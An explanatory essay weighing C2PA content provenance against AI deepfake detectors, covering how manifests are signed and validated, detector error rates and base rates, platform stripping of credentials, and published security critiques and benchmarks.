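# Provenance or Detection: The Debate over C2PA and Deepfake Detectors

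## What provenance and detection can each establish

A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video generated or altered with AI to pass for genuine. The two main technical defences are provenance and detection. Provenance attaches a signed record to a media file so that people can later check where the file came from and how it was edited. Detection uses a classifier, a program that has learned to sort examples into categories, to score how likely the file's content is to be synthetic.

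Provenance and detection compete for money, legal backing and public trust, and the people who build one often doubt the other. Reality Defender, which sells detectors, dismisses watermarking in its *Frequently Asked Questions* because it would need every maker of generative models to cooperate, which the company considers impossible. Researchers at Microsoft, which helped found the leading provenance standard, lean the other way. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors can never be fully reliable and that a digital signature on the original file is "the only trustable protection" against a claim that a real image is fake. Microsoft also builds detectors, however, and the paper gives them a supporting role. Much of this disagreement, though not all of it, goes away once it is clear what each tool can establish.

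The standard that Microsoft backs comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the specification is also called C2PA. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, according to the online encyclopedia AgentWiki. The specification's design grew partly out of a Microsoft Research prototype for certifying news. C2PA released a draft in September 2021 and the first full version in January 2022. Its records are publicly known as Content Credentials, and in February 2026 C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of them. Commercial detection is about as new. Reality Defender was founded in 2021 and joined Y Combinator's Winter 2022 batch, according to Y Combinator's *Reality Defender* page.

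### How C2PA signs and checks a file

Version 2.3 of the specification uses the example of a photograph (C2PA, 2026). When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes statements about the picture, called assertions. These might include the camera model, the location and a thumbnail of the image. An ordinary record must include one assertion that lists the actions that produced the file, such as "created" or "edited", and another that contains a hash of the file (C2PA, 2025).

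A hash is a short code that a fixed formula computes from data. The same data always produce the same code, any change produces a different one, and finding a second file that matches is practically impossible. The camera next lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key could have made it. Because the assertions include a hash of the picture, a later change to the picture, an assertion or the claim will no longer match the signature or one of the hashes. The camera embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the image file as a bundle called the manifest.

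The manifest also carries a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular signer. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise a secure site. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts, and authorities join it through a conformance programme that opened in 2025. The signer is typically a device or software. The core standard does not identify the person holding the camera, although extensions can.

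Editing programs and AI generators go through the same steps. When an editor that supports C2PA opens a signed photograph, it validates the old manifest, keeps it as the record of an "ingredient", and adds a new manifest with its own list of edits and a fresh hash. The history can grow like a family tree. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that the finished file does not usually contain the ingredient's original data, so nobody can recompute the old hash later. Anyone verifying the file has to rely on the editor's record that the earlier validation succeeded.

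A validator is the software that examines all this at the other end. Its main steps are these:

1. It uses the public key to confirm that nobody has altered the manifest since the signer signed it.
2. It traces the signer's certificate back to the authority behind it and looks for that authority on the trust list.
3. It computes a new hash from the file and compares it with the hash in the manifest.

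The C2PA specification grades manifests at three levels. A Well-Formed manifest follows the format. A Valid manifest also has a sound signature from a certificate that was in date and not revoked. A Trusted manifest meets both requirements and has a signer that the trust list covers. Someone who sets up their own certificate authority can therefore produce a Valid manifest, but ordinary validators will not grade it Trusted.

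"Trusted" is an unfortunate word here because it describes the signer, not the statements. A validator can establish that a known product attached these assertions to this file and that both are intact, but it cannot check whether the assertions were accurate when the product wrote them. Young and colleagues point out that the owner of a personal computer can usually tamper with the signing program, in which case a valid signature may be attached to a false history. Even the narrower guarantees depend on the specification being sound, which Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*.

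### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector needs no record from the file's maker. Its developers collect large sets of genuine and synthetic media, label each example, and train a model to tell them apart. The model learns distinguishing patterns, many of them too subtle for a person to notice. Vendors often combine several models because no single one catches every kind of manipulation. They may also limit what the detector covers. Reality Defender's *How Deepfake Detection Works in Production* describes a product that analyzes only people's faces and voices, so a synthetic picture of a burning building is outside its scope.

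A detector gives each file a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a file counts as fake. Reality Defender uses two thresholds, with a "suspicious" band between them, and sets them differently for different media. According to its help page *How do I interpret model scores for image video and audio*, a video scoring 50% is suspicious, while a voice recording has to score 55%. From 65% upwards, the company is "confident" that a voice is AI-generated. If 65% were a literal probability, about a third of the recordings with that score would be genuine, which is hard to reconcile with being "confident", so it is safer to read such a score as a position on the vendor's own scale.

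Wherever the threshold sits, a detector can make two kinds of error. It can miss a fake (a false negative) or flag a genuine file (a false positive). Two measures track them:

- Recall = fakes flagged ÷ all fakes.
- Specificity = genuine files left unflagged ÷ all genuine files.

The false-positive rate is one minus specificity. Suppose a detector examines 100 fakes and 100 genuine files. At a low threshold it flags 90 of the fakes and 20 of the genuine files, which gives a recall of 90% and a specificity of 80%. At a higher threshold the same model might flag 70 fakes and 2 genuine files, for a recall of 70% and a specificity of 98%. The operator sets the threshold by deciding which mistakes to accept, and a bank screening callers may reasonably decide differently from a newspaper checking a war photograph.

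A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a buyer. In *REALIS* (2026), a test of image detectors, three detectors flagged fewer than 1% of real images at the common threshold of 0.5, while another flagged more than half. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents its own detection system, recommends fixing a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, and reporting recall at that rate. A detector can do well on measures that average over all thresholds and still catch very few fakes at a cautious threshold. Studies reviewed in *VendorBench-100* (2026) have also found that results tend to worsen outside the laboratory.

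### Watermarks and fingerprints

Two other techniques fall between signed records and classifiers. A watermark is a signal, usually too faint for people to notice, that the maker's software adds by slightly changing the image, sound or video. A matching decoder reads it back. Because the signal is in the content rather than in attached metadata, it can survive when a platform discards the manifest. Watermarking works only if someone marked the file beforehand, as with provenance, and its results are probabilistic, as with detection. A decoder can miss a real watermark or report one that is not there. Attackers can also remove or forge watermarks.

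A fingerprint is a compact code that software computes from the content without changing the file. The software then searches a database for the same or a similar code. Unlike the hash in a manifest, a fingerprint is meant to stay the same through small changes such as resizing. This makes it useful for finding copies but poor at proving that a copy is exact, since two different images can occasionally share a code. The search works only if someone has already stored the original's code. C2PA allows both fingerprints and watermarks for finding a lost manifest.

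The word "detection" has a broad and a narrow sense. In a 2024 report, the US standards agency NIST included reading metadata and watermarks under "synthetic content detection", according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Young and colleagues use "AI detection tools" only for software that recognises generated media in general, without looking for a deliberately added mark. The two camps are arguing about detection in this narrower sense.

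### Four questions that the debate runs together

When people ask whether a picture is "real", they may want to know any of the following:

- Where did the file come from?
- Has it changed since someone signed it?
- Did AI make it?
- Did the event it depicts happen?

A manifest is a better source than a detector for establishing a file's origin. It identifies the signer and gives the signer's account of how the file was made, though the reliability of that account depends on the signer's honesty and security. A detector can at most suggest which AI model produced a synthetic file. It cannot show who made a genuine recording, or when and where.

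C2PA is best at showing whether a file has changed since it was signed, because it compares hashes and does not have to judge the content. The comparison covers only the data that the signer included in the hash, and it does not distinguish minor edits from major ones. If a program that ignores C2PA compresses a photograph slightly, the match fails just as it would if the program had swapped a face. Detectors can find traces of manipulation, but they have no original to compare against, so they cannot establish that a file is the one that left the camera.

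Both tools can address whether AI made a file, and here they are rivals. C2PA relies on disclosure by the generator, which, if it supports the standard, marks its output as AI-made in a dedicated field of the manifest. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, an independent review, stresses that the system recognises only information that someone put there on purpose and does not look for signs of AI. If the generator never signs, or the user strips the manifest, there is nothing to read. A detector works without anyone's cooperation, but it makes errors. The question is also getting harder to answer with yes or no, since phones apply AI touch-ups automatically and editors mix real and generated material. For such mixtures, a manifest that lists each AI edit and its place in the image is much more informative than a detector's overall score.

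Neither tool can settle whether the depicted event happened. C2PA states that provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". A detector has the same limit, because footage of an old flood is still real when someone captions it as this morning's.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "authenticity", which is part of C2PA's name. C2PA defines it as a set of facts about a file that cryptography can show to be free of tampering. Golaszewski and colleagues use it to mean that content truthfully represents events in the world. A file can easily meet C2PA's definition while misrepresenting what happened.

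### Four test files

An AI tool can generate a portrait of a person who does not exist and sign it honestly. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, the manifest must record that the tool created the image and what kind of source it came from, so the validator reports a known generator, an intact file and an AI origin. A detector that works well will also flag the portrait, but this adds little to the maker's own declaration. C2PA's explainer describes a badge that tells users the asset and its provenance are "authentic and intact", and this portrait qualifies for one. The cryptography cannot prevent users from mistakenly taking the badge to mean that the person is real. A fraudster would probably remove the manifest, leaving only the detector to flag the image as AI-generated.

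Suppose a photographer hires actors to stage a street fight and photographs them with a signing camera. The validator confirms that the image came from that camera and has not changed. The detector correctly gives it a low score because no AI was involved. Both tools have worked, but the viewer is still deceived. Evidence from outside the file would help, such as other witnesses, other footage, or a reporter who was there. A trustworthy signer would help too, but a certificate that identifies only the camera doesn't show whether the photographer is honest.

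Genuine phone footage without a signature is a harder case for provenance. Suppose a bystander films a violent arrest on a phone that does not support C2PA. The validator finds no manifest, the same result it would return for a deepfake from a generator that never signs. C2PA's own answer to whether people should distrust unsigned media begins with "Maybe" and advises against judging a file purely on whether it has credentials. That seems right while most files have none, although Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as signing spreads. A detector can offer some evidence here. Because the footage is genuine, any flag would be a false alarm, so the relevant measure is the detector's specificity. A false alarm would be damaging if the police department cited it. A low score would be modest evidence that the video is genuine, but would not show where or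 when the arrest took place.

The last file is a screenshot of a signed photograph. A screenshot is a new file made from whatever is on the display, so it does not carry the photograph's manifest. The validator again finds no manifest, even though a signed original exists. If someone instead crops the original in a program that leaves the old manifest attached, the hashes disagree and the validator can report a change. The screenshot has no hash to compare, so its missing manifest is not a sign of tampering. A detector should still classify the picture as a photograph, although resizing and recompression can disturb the patterns it relies on. A watermark or fingerprint might lead back to the original's manifest, but the hash in that manifest will not match the screenshot, so it cannot certify the screenshot as an exact copy. If the photographer has kept the signed original, she can provide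 it for comparison.

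## The argument for proving that authentic media is real

Supporters of provenance want signed originals to become normal, so that people prove which media is genuine instead of hunting for fakes. Alex Bores, a New York legislator then running for Congress, made this case especially confidently in late 2025, telling a Bloomberg podcast that deepfakes are "a solvable problem" (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a 'solvable problem'*). Bores compared C2PA to HTTPS, the system of certificates that lets a browser verify a bank's website. He wants most legitimate media to carry signed records, and people to be sceptical of images that have none.

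Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects platforms to get worse at recognising AI content as it becomes more realistic. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he wrote that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". He meant that camera makers could sign images at capture. Engadget points out that this would suit his employer, Meta, because much of the work would pass from platforms to camera makers.

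In the NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), the cyber agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which have no product to sell, urged organisations to start preparing for C2PA. They think detection will still be needed but call it a "cat and mouse game".

None of these advocates sets out the whole argument. It needs five premises:

1. Signatures do not weaken as AI generators improve, and only a signature on the original protects genuine media from claims that it is fake.
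2. Enough honest producers will sign.
3. Their credentials will reach viewers.
4. Credentials are hard to forge.
5. A missing credential will then be a reason for suspicion.

### Signatures and the liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, considers how this could work at the International Criminal Court. A commander shown on video giving an unlawful order might say that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, the claim may delay the trial or force an expensive dispute between experts.

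Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as false before generative AI, when WITNESS, the human rights organisation he leads, began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago.

The first half of the premise seems right. A signature's strength depends on the mathematics and the secrecy of the private key, so a generator that makes a flawless picture is no closer to having the key. Detectors, by contrast, have to keep up with each new generator. However, an attacker does not need to break the mathematics if they can get a camera to sign the wrong picture.

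Footage can be authenticated without a C2PA signature. Before C2PA existed, investigators did this by comparing footage with satellite images, weather records and witness testimony. Social-media videos were central to the International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. Dashti proposes a procedure for reducing the liar's dividend that doesn't require a signature either. The party presenting a video would first give a basic account of its origin. Anyone who then wanted closer scrutiny would need a more specific reason than the possibility that the video is fake.

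Advocates can fairly reply that such work takes experts and time. A voter who sees a disputed clip the night before an election has neither, but a validator can check a signature in seconds. Signatures are still worth having because they are probably the fastest and cheapest protection for genuine media.

### Will enough producers sign?

Signing has spread quickly among device makers. In 2025, Google announced that its Pixel 10 phones would attach Content Credentials to every photo taken with the built-in camera app (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). Sony released the first C2PA camcorder the same year. In September 2026, Apple announced a signing feature for the iPhone 18 Pro (Gil, 2026, *Apple Launches Feature to Prove iPhone 18 Photos Are Not AI Generated*).

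Apple takes its own approach with a feature called Reference Image. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains that the camera sensor signs the raw data before it leaves the hardware. If the user later wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check that signature, process the data as little as possible and add Apple's signature. The user can edit the ordinary photo freely and still have a second image that shows what the sensor captured.

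Reference Image is opt-in, however, which Bores himself regards as the weak point. "The challenge is the creator has to attach it," he said, so he wants signing to be the default. *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain't Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, from the security blog flyingpenguin, attacks his HTTPS comparison on the same ground. It argues that websites adopted HTTPS because browsers enforced it and the payment-card industry punished companies that failed to protect data. Nobody has similar power over individual creators. Platforms could gain it by refusing to display unsigned media, but that would shut out most of what people now post.

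The best reply is that creators may not need to do anything. Google and Apple control the software on nearly all smartphones, and the Pixel 10 already signs photos automatically. Professional newsrooms have a harder time because every program in the production chain has to support C2PA. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (Kodera, 2026), a Japanese-language article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, reports that Adobe Premiere supports C2PA but specialist news-editing programs do not.

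Some honest people also have good reasons not to sign their media. Masnick, the editor of the blog Techdirt, retells a scenario from a WITNESS report about a documentary filmmaker whose C2PA-enabled software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the provenance data could reveal who she is. Camera makers have tried to reduce this risk. Google says that nobody can use the Pixel's certificates to link photos to each other or to their owner, and Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image. These protections are reassuring, but they don't cover what an editing program records afterwards.

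How many producers need to sign their media depends on the goal. A photographer can defend a single photograph with one signature, which is already practical for anyone with the right device. Unsigned photographs would become suspicious in general only if nearly everyone signed, and that is a long way off.

### Do credentials reach viewers?

In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI and marking the video as AI-generated, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to see. YouTube's owner, Google, sits on C2PA's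 steering committee, as do Meta and Microsoft, which own three of the other big platforms.

The online publication Indicator ran a larger audit that month. It published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 of them, or about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that every platform except Instagram had improved, but none labelled more than about two-thirds of the test content.

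The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, explained many of the failures. Generators record the AI label in different places. OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA manifest, though they use different versions of the standard, while Meta puts it in an older metadata field that IPTC maintains. The table combines Indicator's March results with IPTC's account.

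| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's field |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA and Meta's field, but not Google's C2PA |
| YouTube | About 50% | All OpenAI content, but not Meta's field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Meta's field, but apparently not C2PA |

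LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, which fits a score of 67%. Engineers can fix this failure, which is encouraging. "Tech platforms have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow," said Brendan Quinn, who runs the council, but he thinks they lack the will. They may also dislike the cost of the extra data. A manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, according to the blogger Sean Goedecke, and large platforms handle enormous numbers of files.

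This argument needs credentials on genuine photographs to reach viewers, and both audits are indirect evidence on that because they measured labels on AI-made content. The Washington Post's finding is more damaging, since a platform that removes the manifest from a Sora video probably removes it from a signed news photograph too. A platform can also read a manifest, apply a label and then discard the manifest, so a high labelling score would not mean that viewers could check the manifest themselves.

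C2PA's leaders do not deny the gap. Andrew Jenks, its executive chair, told the Post that the industry "must continue evolving our approaches". Andy Parsons of Adobe, which builds Content Credentials into its own products, conceded to Indicator that display was "inconsistent". He said that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing it, and that he expected more of them to display it within months. The March audit partly supports him. In September 2026, Google Messages also began showing Content Credentials. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) explains that the feature works only on Android and that the user has to press and hold the picture, tap "Info" and look for "How this was made". Few people are likely to do that for a picture they have no reason to doubt.

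Watermarks may help recover stripped credentials, and new labelling laws may push platforms to act. What platforms do also matters less to a court or a picture editor, who can ask the photographer directly for the original file.

### How hard are credentials to forge?

Golaszewski and colleagues published the most thorough challenge to C2PA's security in April 2026. They accept the underlying cryptography but conclude that C2PA combines it badly and fails to meet even its own security goals. One of them works at the NSA, which had urged adoption fifteen months earlier.

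Their first finding is that someone can replace the timestamp in a C2PA file without the validator detecting the change. A file can include a timestamp from an outside service, but nothing in the signed data refers to it. This matters in cases such as a dispute over an airstrike, where the date of a photograph may be in question.

The team also found that validators accept certificates they should reject. When a signing key is compromised, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate, but C2PA's rules make checking for revocation optional, partly because the check can expose information about the user. For example, Nikon revoked a certificate in November 2025 after a researcher, Adam Horshack, demonstrated that its Z6 III camera could sign an AI-made image. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the image's signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid.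 Neither mentioned the revocation, though both had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine their code.

Genuine media can fail the checks as well. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates partly caused such failures. War-crimes trials often begin many years after the events, so these failures are a serious weakness for the evidence that most needs protection.

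C2PA has fixed some of these faults. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, though they do not list which ones in their summary. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA appears not to have published a reply to the study. In C2PA's defence, many of these faults lie in how validators check a file, and developers can correct them with better rules and updates. The researchers think C2PA could become a useful tool, but for now they advise against relying on it for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

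Validators can do little when the camera itself signs something false. In August 2026, the researcher David Buchanan reported in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that he had used a phone with C2PA's highest security rating to obtain valid camera credentials for an AI-made image.

Apple's design may be stronger, because the signing happens in the sensor and Apple can revoke every image from a sensor that it no longer trusts. Gregory considers it the most reliable approach to capture so far. Part of its protection is an AI model that scores whether the raw data look like the output of an Apple sensor, so even this system for proving authenticity uses something close to a detector as a second check.

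Credentials are probably hard enough to forge that a casual hoaxer won't bother, but a government or a well-funded fraudster might. Once forgeries are known to exist, liars also regain part of the liar's dividend. The commander in Dashti's example could no longer simply say that the video was fake, but he could say that someone had compromised the camera, though that claim is more specific and investigators can test it.

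### When is a missing credential suspicious?

Bores wants people to be sceptical of images without credentials. *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible*, in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, goes further and predicts that people would eventually assume anything unverified was AI-generated. Christian Paquin of Microsoft Research imagines a milder version in *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026), with platforms flagging or prioritising media that has a verified origin. Unsigned media would then lose visibility even if nobody called it fake.

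How strongly a missing credential suggests a fake depends on the earlier premises, as some invented percentages show. Suppose, generously, that no fake carries a camera credential. If 5% of genuine photographs reach viewers with credentials, then 95% of genuine photographs and all fakes arrive without them. A missing credential then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, which is almost no evidence. If 95% of genuine photographs arrived with credentials, the multiplier would be 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. But if photographers signed 95% of their pictures and platforms stripped half of those signatures, the multiplier would fall to about 1.9. Even near-universal signing would therefore achieve little if platforms kept discarding the records.

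Even a multiplier of 20 would be unfair to some people, because the remaining unsigned photographs would not be a random sample. Many would come from people with old phones, people who received a file through a messaging app that strips metadata, and people who had to hide their identity. Dashti argues that a missing credential cannot be grounds for rejecting evidence that victims, witnesses or journalists collect in war zones with ordinary devices. A court that demanded perfect provenance would exclude too much genuine evidence. It would also give the liar's dividend a new form, since the accused could cite the missing signature to cast doubt on genuine evidence.

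The cyber agencies agree with the witnesses. "Lack of provenance information should not automatically make media less trustworthy," they write, because people may withhold it for privacy or lack the technology. They expect that widespread signing could still lead the public to suspect unsigned media. Bores describes that suspicion as the goal, while the agencies treat it as a side effect to watch for.

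The premise is much more convincing for a particular source or setting. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) argues for authenticated images wherever AI helps make important decisions, such as those on insurance claims. Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells this technology, and he admits that it will take time to become ubiquitous. But an insurer doesn't have to wait for that, because it can tell its customers to photograph damage with a signing app. An unsigned photograph then becomes a fair reason to ask questions, if the insurer offers an alternative to people who can't use the app.

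Broadcasters can do something similar with their own footage. Kodera writes that people once expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that the task is now to sign what is real, and he presents Ukraine's public broadcaster as the wartime example. A broadcaster has a known name, its own equipment and a strong interest in defending its footage against denial, so it can benefit from signing even if bystanders never do. If it signs everything it publishes, an unsigned clip bearing its logo deserves suspicion, at least until someone compares it with the broadcaster's own copy. A missing signature is no reason to suspect a bystander's video from the same city, because nobody had reason to expect one.

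## The argument for spotting fakes

Validators can't assess unsigned media, and detection firms hope to fill that gap. Reality Defender and its chief executive, Ben Colman, have argued at length that detectors are the answer, and they earn money when customers agree. Their posts and interviews add up to four premises:

1. People who want to deceive will not label their fakes, and they can use open models that add no marks.
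2. A detector needs no cooperation from the companies that make generators or run platforms.
3. Detectors are accurate enough to act on.
4. Detectors can keep pace with new generators.

Reality Defender's *Deepfake Detection*, an early company post, concludes that provenance can help but that detectors are the more robust and adaptable defence.

### Fakes that nobody labels

In *The Inadequacy of Deepfake Watermarking*, Colman argues that people who spread misinformation are "unlikely to willingly indicate the artificial nature of their content". They can also privately run open-source models, which add no watermark.

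Fraudsters who use deepfakes would ignore a labelling rule. Colman (2025), in *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive*, recounts how an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters $25.5 million in January 2024. The employee had joined a video call with the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes.

Microsoft has a stake in provenance, but its researchers, Young and colleagues, expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no disclosures. They see detectors as the main defence against such content.

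The premise is true, but it only counts against schemes that rely on labelling AI output. Photographers and broadcasters have good reason to sign their genuine pictures, and this doesn't require deceivers to cooperate. Reality Defender's post blurs this distinction. It also calls C2PA a watermarking scheme and says that provenance requires access to the unaltered original, but C2PA's watermarks are optional and a validator can use the hash in the manifest instead of the original.

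Labels on AI output still have some use, because many harmful fakes come from well-known tools. In February 2026, Colman called it "the absolute wrong assumption" that malicious AI content comes from only a few tools, according to AI Foundation's *Does Big Tech Actually Care About Fighting AI Slop?* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge. But his list of the year's first failures, in *How to Win the War Against AI Slop* (2026), begins with the chatbot Grok, which he said had generated millions of non-consensual images. The owner of a tool like that could mark everything it produces, which would expose careless users, though it would miss determined ones.

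### Whose cooperation a detector needs

Reality Defender says its method "requires no opt-ins from AI-generation companies" and that nobody can get around it with faked metadata. This is right for an organisation checking its own files. A bank, for example, can run a recorded call through a detector without asking the maker of the voice generator for anything.

In Help Net Security's interview *The limits of AI-based deepfake detection*, Colman said that developers need many kinds of deepfakes, along with matching genuine media, to train detectors. He also recommended working with generator companies to get access to their models before launch. Detectors still depend less on these companies' cooperation than C2PA does. If a company refuses early access, developers can usually start collecting its output on launch day, but if it refuses to sign that output, a C2PA validator has no provenance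 data to check.

Social platforms are a bigger difficulty. Colman himself writes that most have no financial incentive to stop low-quality and deceptive AI content, because it drives engagement and advertising revenue. If he is right, they have little reason to run a detector and act on its results, just as they have had little reason to preserve the credentials they strip. His remedy is a public interface, launched in 2025, that lets any developer add Reality Defender's checks to a product. That helps people who look for a check, but most people scrolling through a feed won't look for one. The premise therefore holds for banks, insurers and newsrooms, but not for the public feeds where many people encounter fakes.

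### Accuracy on hard images

Colman's own figures on accuracy are mixed. In 2025 he wrote that the accuracy of leading detectors drops by 45–50% on real-world deepfakes compared with laboratory conditions, while systems that analyse voice, video and behaviour together reach 94–96% "under optimal conditions", which are rarely present in actual fraud.

The first figure appears to come from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of deepfakes that circulated during 2024. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, the 45–50% drop was in the AUC of open-source detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine file, so an AUC of 50% is no better than chance. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. Generators and detectors have both changed since then, so these results are now mostly of historical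 interest.

A more recent test of images is *VendorBench-100*, which researchers at universities in Portugal and India published in July 2026. They gave the same 100 images, 79 fakes and 21 real photographs, to 36 models: five commercial detectors, seven general-purpose AI models and 24 open-source detectors. They chose hard images, including selfies with only the face swapped and genuine photographs with one small AI edit. Most were also small and heavily compressed, which removes fine detail that many detectors rely on. The table compares the five commercial detectors with an imaginary program that always answers "fake".

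| Detector | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.987 | 0.857 | 96% |
| Reality Defender | 0.835 | 0.905 | 85% |
| TruthScan | 0.354 | 1.000 | 49% |
| Hive | 0.304 | 1.000 | 45% |
| Sightengine | 0.253 | 1.000 | 41% |
| Always "fake" | 1.000 | 0.000 | 79% |

An imaginary program that labels every image fake would be right 79 times out of 100, because 79 of the images are fake. It would be more accurate than three commercial products, even though it would wrongly flag every real photograph. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model from Zhipu AI, came close to this behaviour, flagging all 21 real photographs and scoring 71% accuracy.

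Hive's low recall partly reflects the benchmark's threshold of 0.5. Hive's AUC was 0.90, so it usually scored fakes higher than real photographs, but most fakes still scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, with some risk of false alarms.

The specificity figures are uncertain because they rest on only 21 genuine photographs. Reality Defender correctly passed 19 and Neural Defend 18, a difference of one photograph. The 95% confidence interval for Reality Defender's specificity runs from about 70% to 99%. Even Hive's perfect score is weak evidence, since a detector that wrongly flags 13% of genuine photographs would still classify all 21 correctly about one time in twenty. The researchers call their benchmark a stress test and warn against treating its results as a measure of accuracy in the field.

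### When fakes are rare

How often a flag is right depends on the detector's recall and specificity and on the base rate, the share of fakes among all the files checked. Reality Defender's VendorBench-100 figures can illustrate this, although its customers' files will differ from the test images. Suppose the detector examines 100,000 files.

| | 100 of the files are fake | 50,000 of the files are fake |
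|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | about 84 | 41,750 |
| Genuine files flagged | about 9,490 | 4,750 |
| Share of flags that are right | under 1% | about 90% |
| Fakes missed | about 16 | 8,250 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds that a file is fake by 0.835 ÷ 0.095, or about 8.8. That raises odds of 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 114, but even odds to nearly 9 to 1.

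The first column resembles a social platform where fakes are rare. If the platform labelled or removed every flagged post, it would wrong more than 100 honest users for each fake it caught. It would also give the liar's dividend to anyone whose genuine footage it had flagged. Even at 99% specificity, the top of the confidence interval, only about 8% of flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the detector would need a specificity above 99.9%.

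A platform can still use the detector as a filter. The flagged files make up less than a tenth of the total but include most of the fakes, so moderators could start there and give priority to posts that are spreading fast. They would need evidence beyond what they can see and hear, however, because people are poor at recognizing modern fakes.

A fraud investigator is closer to the second column, because the files usually arrive after something looked wrong, such as an odd insurance claim or an urgent request for money. If half of the files are fake, a flag is a good reason to hold a payment and call the customer back on a known number. It isn't enough to accuse anyone, since about one flag in ten would fall on an honest person.

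The investigator should be just as careful with files that pass. Of the 53,500 unflagged files in the second column, about 15% are fake, so a low score is a poor reason to release money. Other checks can be more decisive. Colman describes fraudsters who imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, including his southern Italian accent. The call ended when another executive asked a question only the real chief executive could answer.

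### Video and audio

Video is the weakest area for publicly available detectors. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on short, silent clips of people speaking in public. The collection has 271 real clips and 2,420 fakes from seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. One detector had an AUC of 94% on Celeb-DF++, a set of face swaps and animated faces that the forensics researcher Siwei Lyu helped create. On DF26 its AUC was 50%, which is no better than chance, and the best of the nine reached 70%.

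Detectors look less bad when compared with people. Volunteers recognised only 53% of the DF26 fakes, against 70% of those in DeepSpeak, a collection that Hany Farid, another well-known forensics researcher, made with two colleagues. The volunteers called one generator's fakes "fake" about as often as they called real videos fake. Several detectors did fairly well on the same clips, so detectors can evidently use traces that people don't see.

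DF26 covers academic detectors, so it doesn't show how well commercial products perform. One company, BitMind, has published results for its general video model, which had an AUC of 82% on Deepfake-Eval-2024, slightly above the best earlier commercial result. When BitMind set the threshold to flag only 1% of genuine videos, the model caught 24% of the fakes. On the platform with 100 fakes in 100,000 files, it would correctly flag 24 fakes and wrongly flag about 1,000 genuine files.

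The results for audio are much better. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, tests detectors on 4,524 English clips, half of them genuine, and keeps the labels secret. By late October 2026, 13 of the 28 systems on its leaderboard were at least 95% accurate. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that their company's two models made three errors each. At that error rate, even the platform in the example could expect roughly half of its flags to be right.

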